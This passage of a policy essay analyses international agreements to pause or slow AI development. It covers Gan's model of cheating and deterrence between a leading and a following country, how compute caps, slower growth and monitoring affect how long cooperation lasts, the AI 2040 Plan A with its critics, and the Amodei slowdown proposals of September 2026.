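The model also assumes that falling behind is a serious loss in itself. In its main calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months overtakes the paused leader. The leader is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. If only finishing first mattered, this breakout would achieve nothing, so the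 deadline applies only if a country could exploit a temporary lead.

The threat to restart may also fail to deter cheating if a race is too dangerous. In the simulation behind the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race, so its threat would not be believable. After about six months, safety research during the pause would make a race survivable enough for the threat to become believable. With these risks, cooperation could last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

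Finally, the monitors in the model never raise a false alarm. In the earlier example of monthly reviews, about seven in ten alarms were false even with a fairly accurate indicator. If a government restarted its program after each one, the pause might end even though no one had cheated.

### Capping compute, slowing it or watching it

Governments could stop the installation of new chips, let it continue more slowly, or pay for better monitoring. The table below compares these choices in Gan's main example. The figures with one decimal place come from the paper. The others were calculated by using different growth rates or monitoring costs in its equation for the follower, assuming a pause longer than 36 months.

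| Terms of the pause | Follower's catch-up time after two years | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year (original example) | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 8 months | About 31 |
| Compute doubles each year | 9 months | About 42 |
| Compute grows 1.6-fold a year | 11 months | About 65 |
| No new compute | 15 months | No limit |
| Fourfold growth, monitoring at half the cost | 5.7 months | About 37 |
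| Fourfold growth, equal safety research in both countries | 5.7 months | 25.5 |

Slower compute growth can make agreements last years longer, but only a complete cap keeps growth from eventually ending them. Halving the cost of monitoring gains about as much time as cutting growth from fourfold to somewhat more than twofold a year. Equal safety research also helps, by making cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable. All these dates rest on the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank as compute grew, agreements would end sooner.

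A cap would require companies to give up most of their planned growth and governments to watch chip factories as well as data centers. Some proposals limit the use of compute instead. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people keep using today's AI. A limit on training does not by itself reduce the number of chips a government could use in a dash to superintelligence if it left the agreement.

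### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach and lets compute grow enormously under joint control. Its recommended scenario, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and hold back new software techniques, so AI improves mainly through additional chips. In 2035 they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and spend the next five years making more advanced AI safe.

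Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how each country would check on the other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can inspect. The planners estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement.

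These safeguards address hidden chips, but declared chips could be a greater danger. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favorable review, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in compute production and an American cap of 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032. The cap is more than 160 times what the United States is likely to have at the end of 2026. The example project that takes 3.5 months today would, in theory, take less than a day with half the compute allowed under the cap.

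Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection in detail. The research group calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed, the acceleration would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 than if it had begun without the agreement. In 2040, an acceleration that would otherwise have taken a year could be over in a day. Companies would also have a stock of forbidden techniques ready to use.

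These speeds are probably too high. A reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, where the essay is titled *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, points out that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones, no matter how many chips are available. *Plan A by AI 2040* also questions whether a faster acceleration would be more dangerous, because researchers would know more about AI safety by then. But even if the acceleration took several weeks, a rival would have far less time to respond than the months in Gan's model.

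Plan A would make each country's compute easy for the other to destroy. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. In the Cold War, fear of retaliation gave each side a reason not to strike. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim of cheating from enforcing the agreement, because if it destroyed the cheater's data centers, the cheater would destroy its data centers in return. The cheater might also have copied its improved models elsewhere before the attack. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy run by robots.

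Forethought would start by banning new compute and improving AI slowly through software. It argues that adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy valuable ones. But software is easier to steal than hardware, and new techniques may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought sympathizes with Plan A overall and is unsure which approach is safer, but leans toward starting with software because that keeps more options open.

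In Gan's terms, one advantage of Plan A's pause is that compute would grow more slowly after 2034, between 1.3-fold and twofold a year according to the figures Forethought quotes. In the table, cooperation would outlast the five-year pause at the middle of that range, but not at twofold growth. The main disadvantage is that Plan A would publish all algorithms and give China 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040, compared with 35 percent for the United States. The two countries would then be much more alike than the leader and follower in the table, so each would have less time to respond.

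### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement in Amodei's plan. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models before release. An even harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing this process from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and that doing so could make it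 much safer.

Gan's model partly supports that claim. A leader that kept 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent, would stay ahead of a follower racing at full speed. But its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to respond to anything unexpected. A speed limit that only the leader obeyed would have to be well above that minimum to be safe, but the limit could be much lower if both countries obeyed it.

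Without waiting for governments, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and OpenAI promised to follow. If a rival government trusted the evaluators, this could help it judge whether a company was keeping to a speed limit. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that skeptics told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

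An agreement between governments looked less likely. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and experts interviewed for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect him and President Xi to agree to one when they met later that month. In China, the state-run Global Times dismissed the companies' appeal as an attempt to protect their market position and noted that they were still expanding their computing power (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026).

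The newspaper has its own reasons to be suspicious, but allowing compute to expand is a real weakness in the proposals. None of the measures that ABC News describes would limit the number of chips, so either government could later abandon the speed limit and move much faster than it could have at the start.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. Those treaties limited hardware that satellites could count, so the comparison would better suit a cap on compute. A speed limit would instead restrict how companies use a growing stock of hardware.
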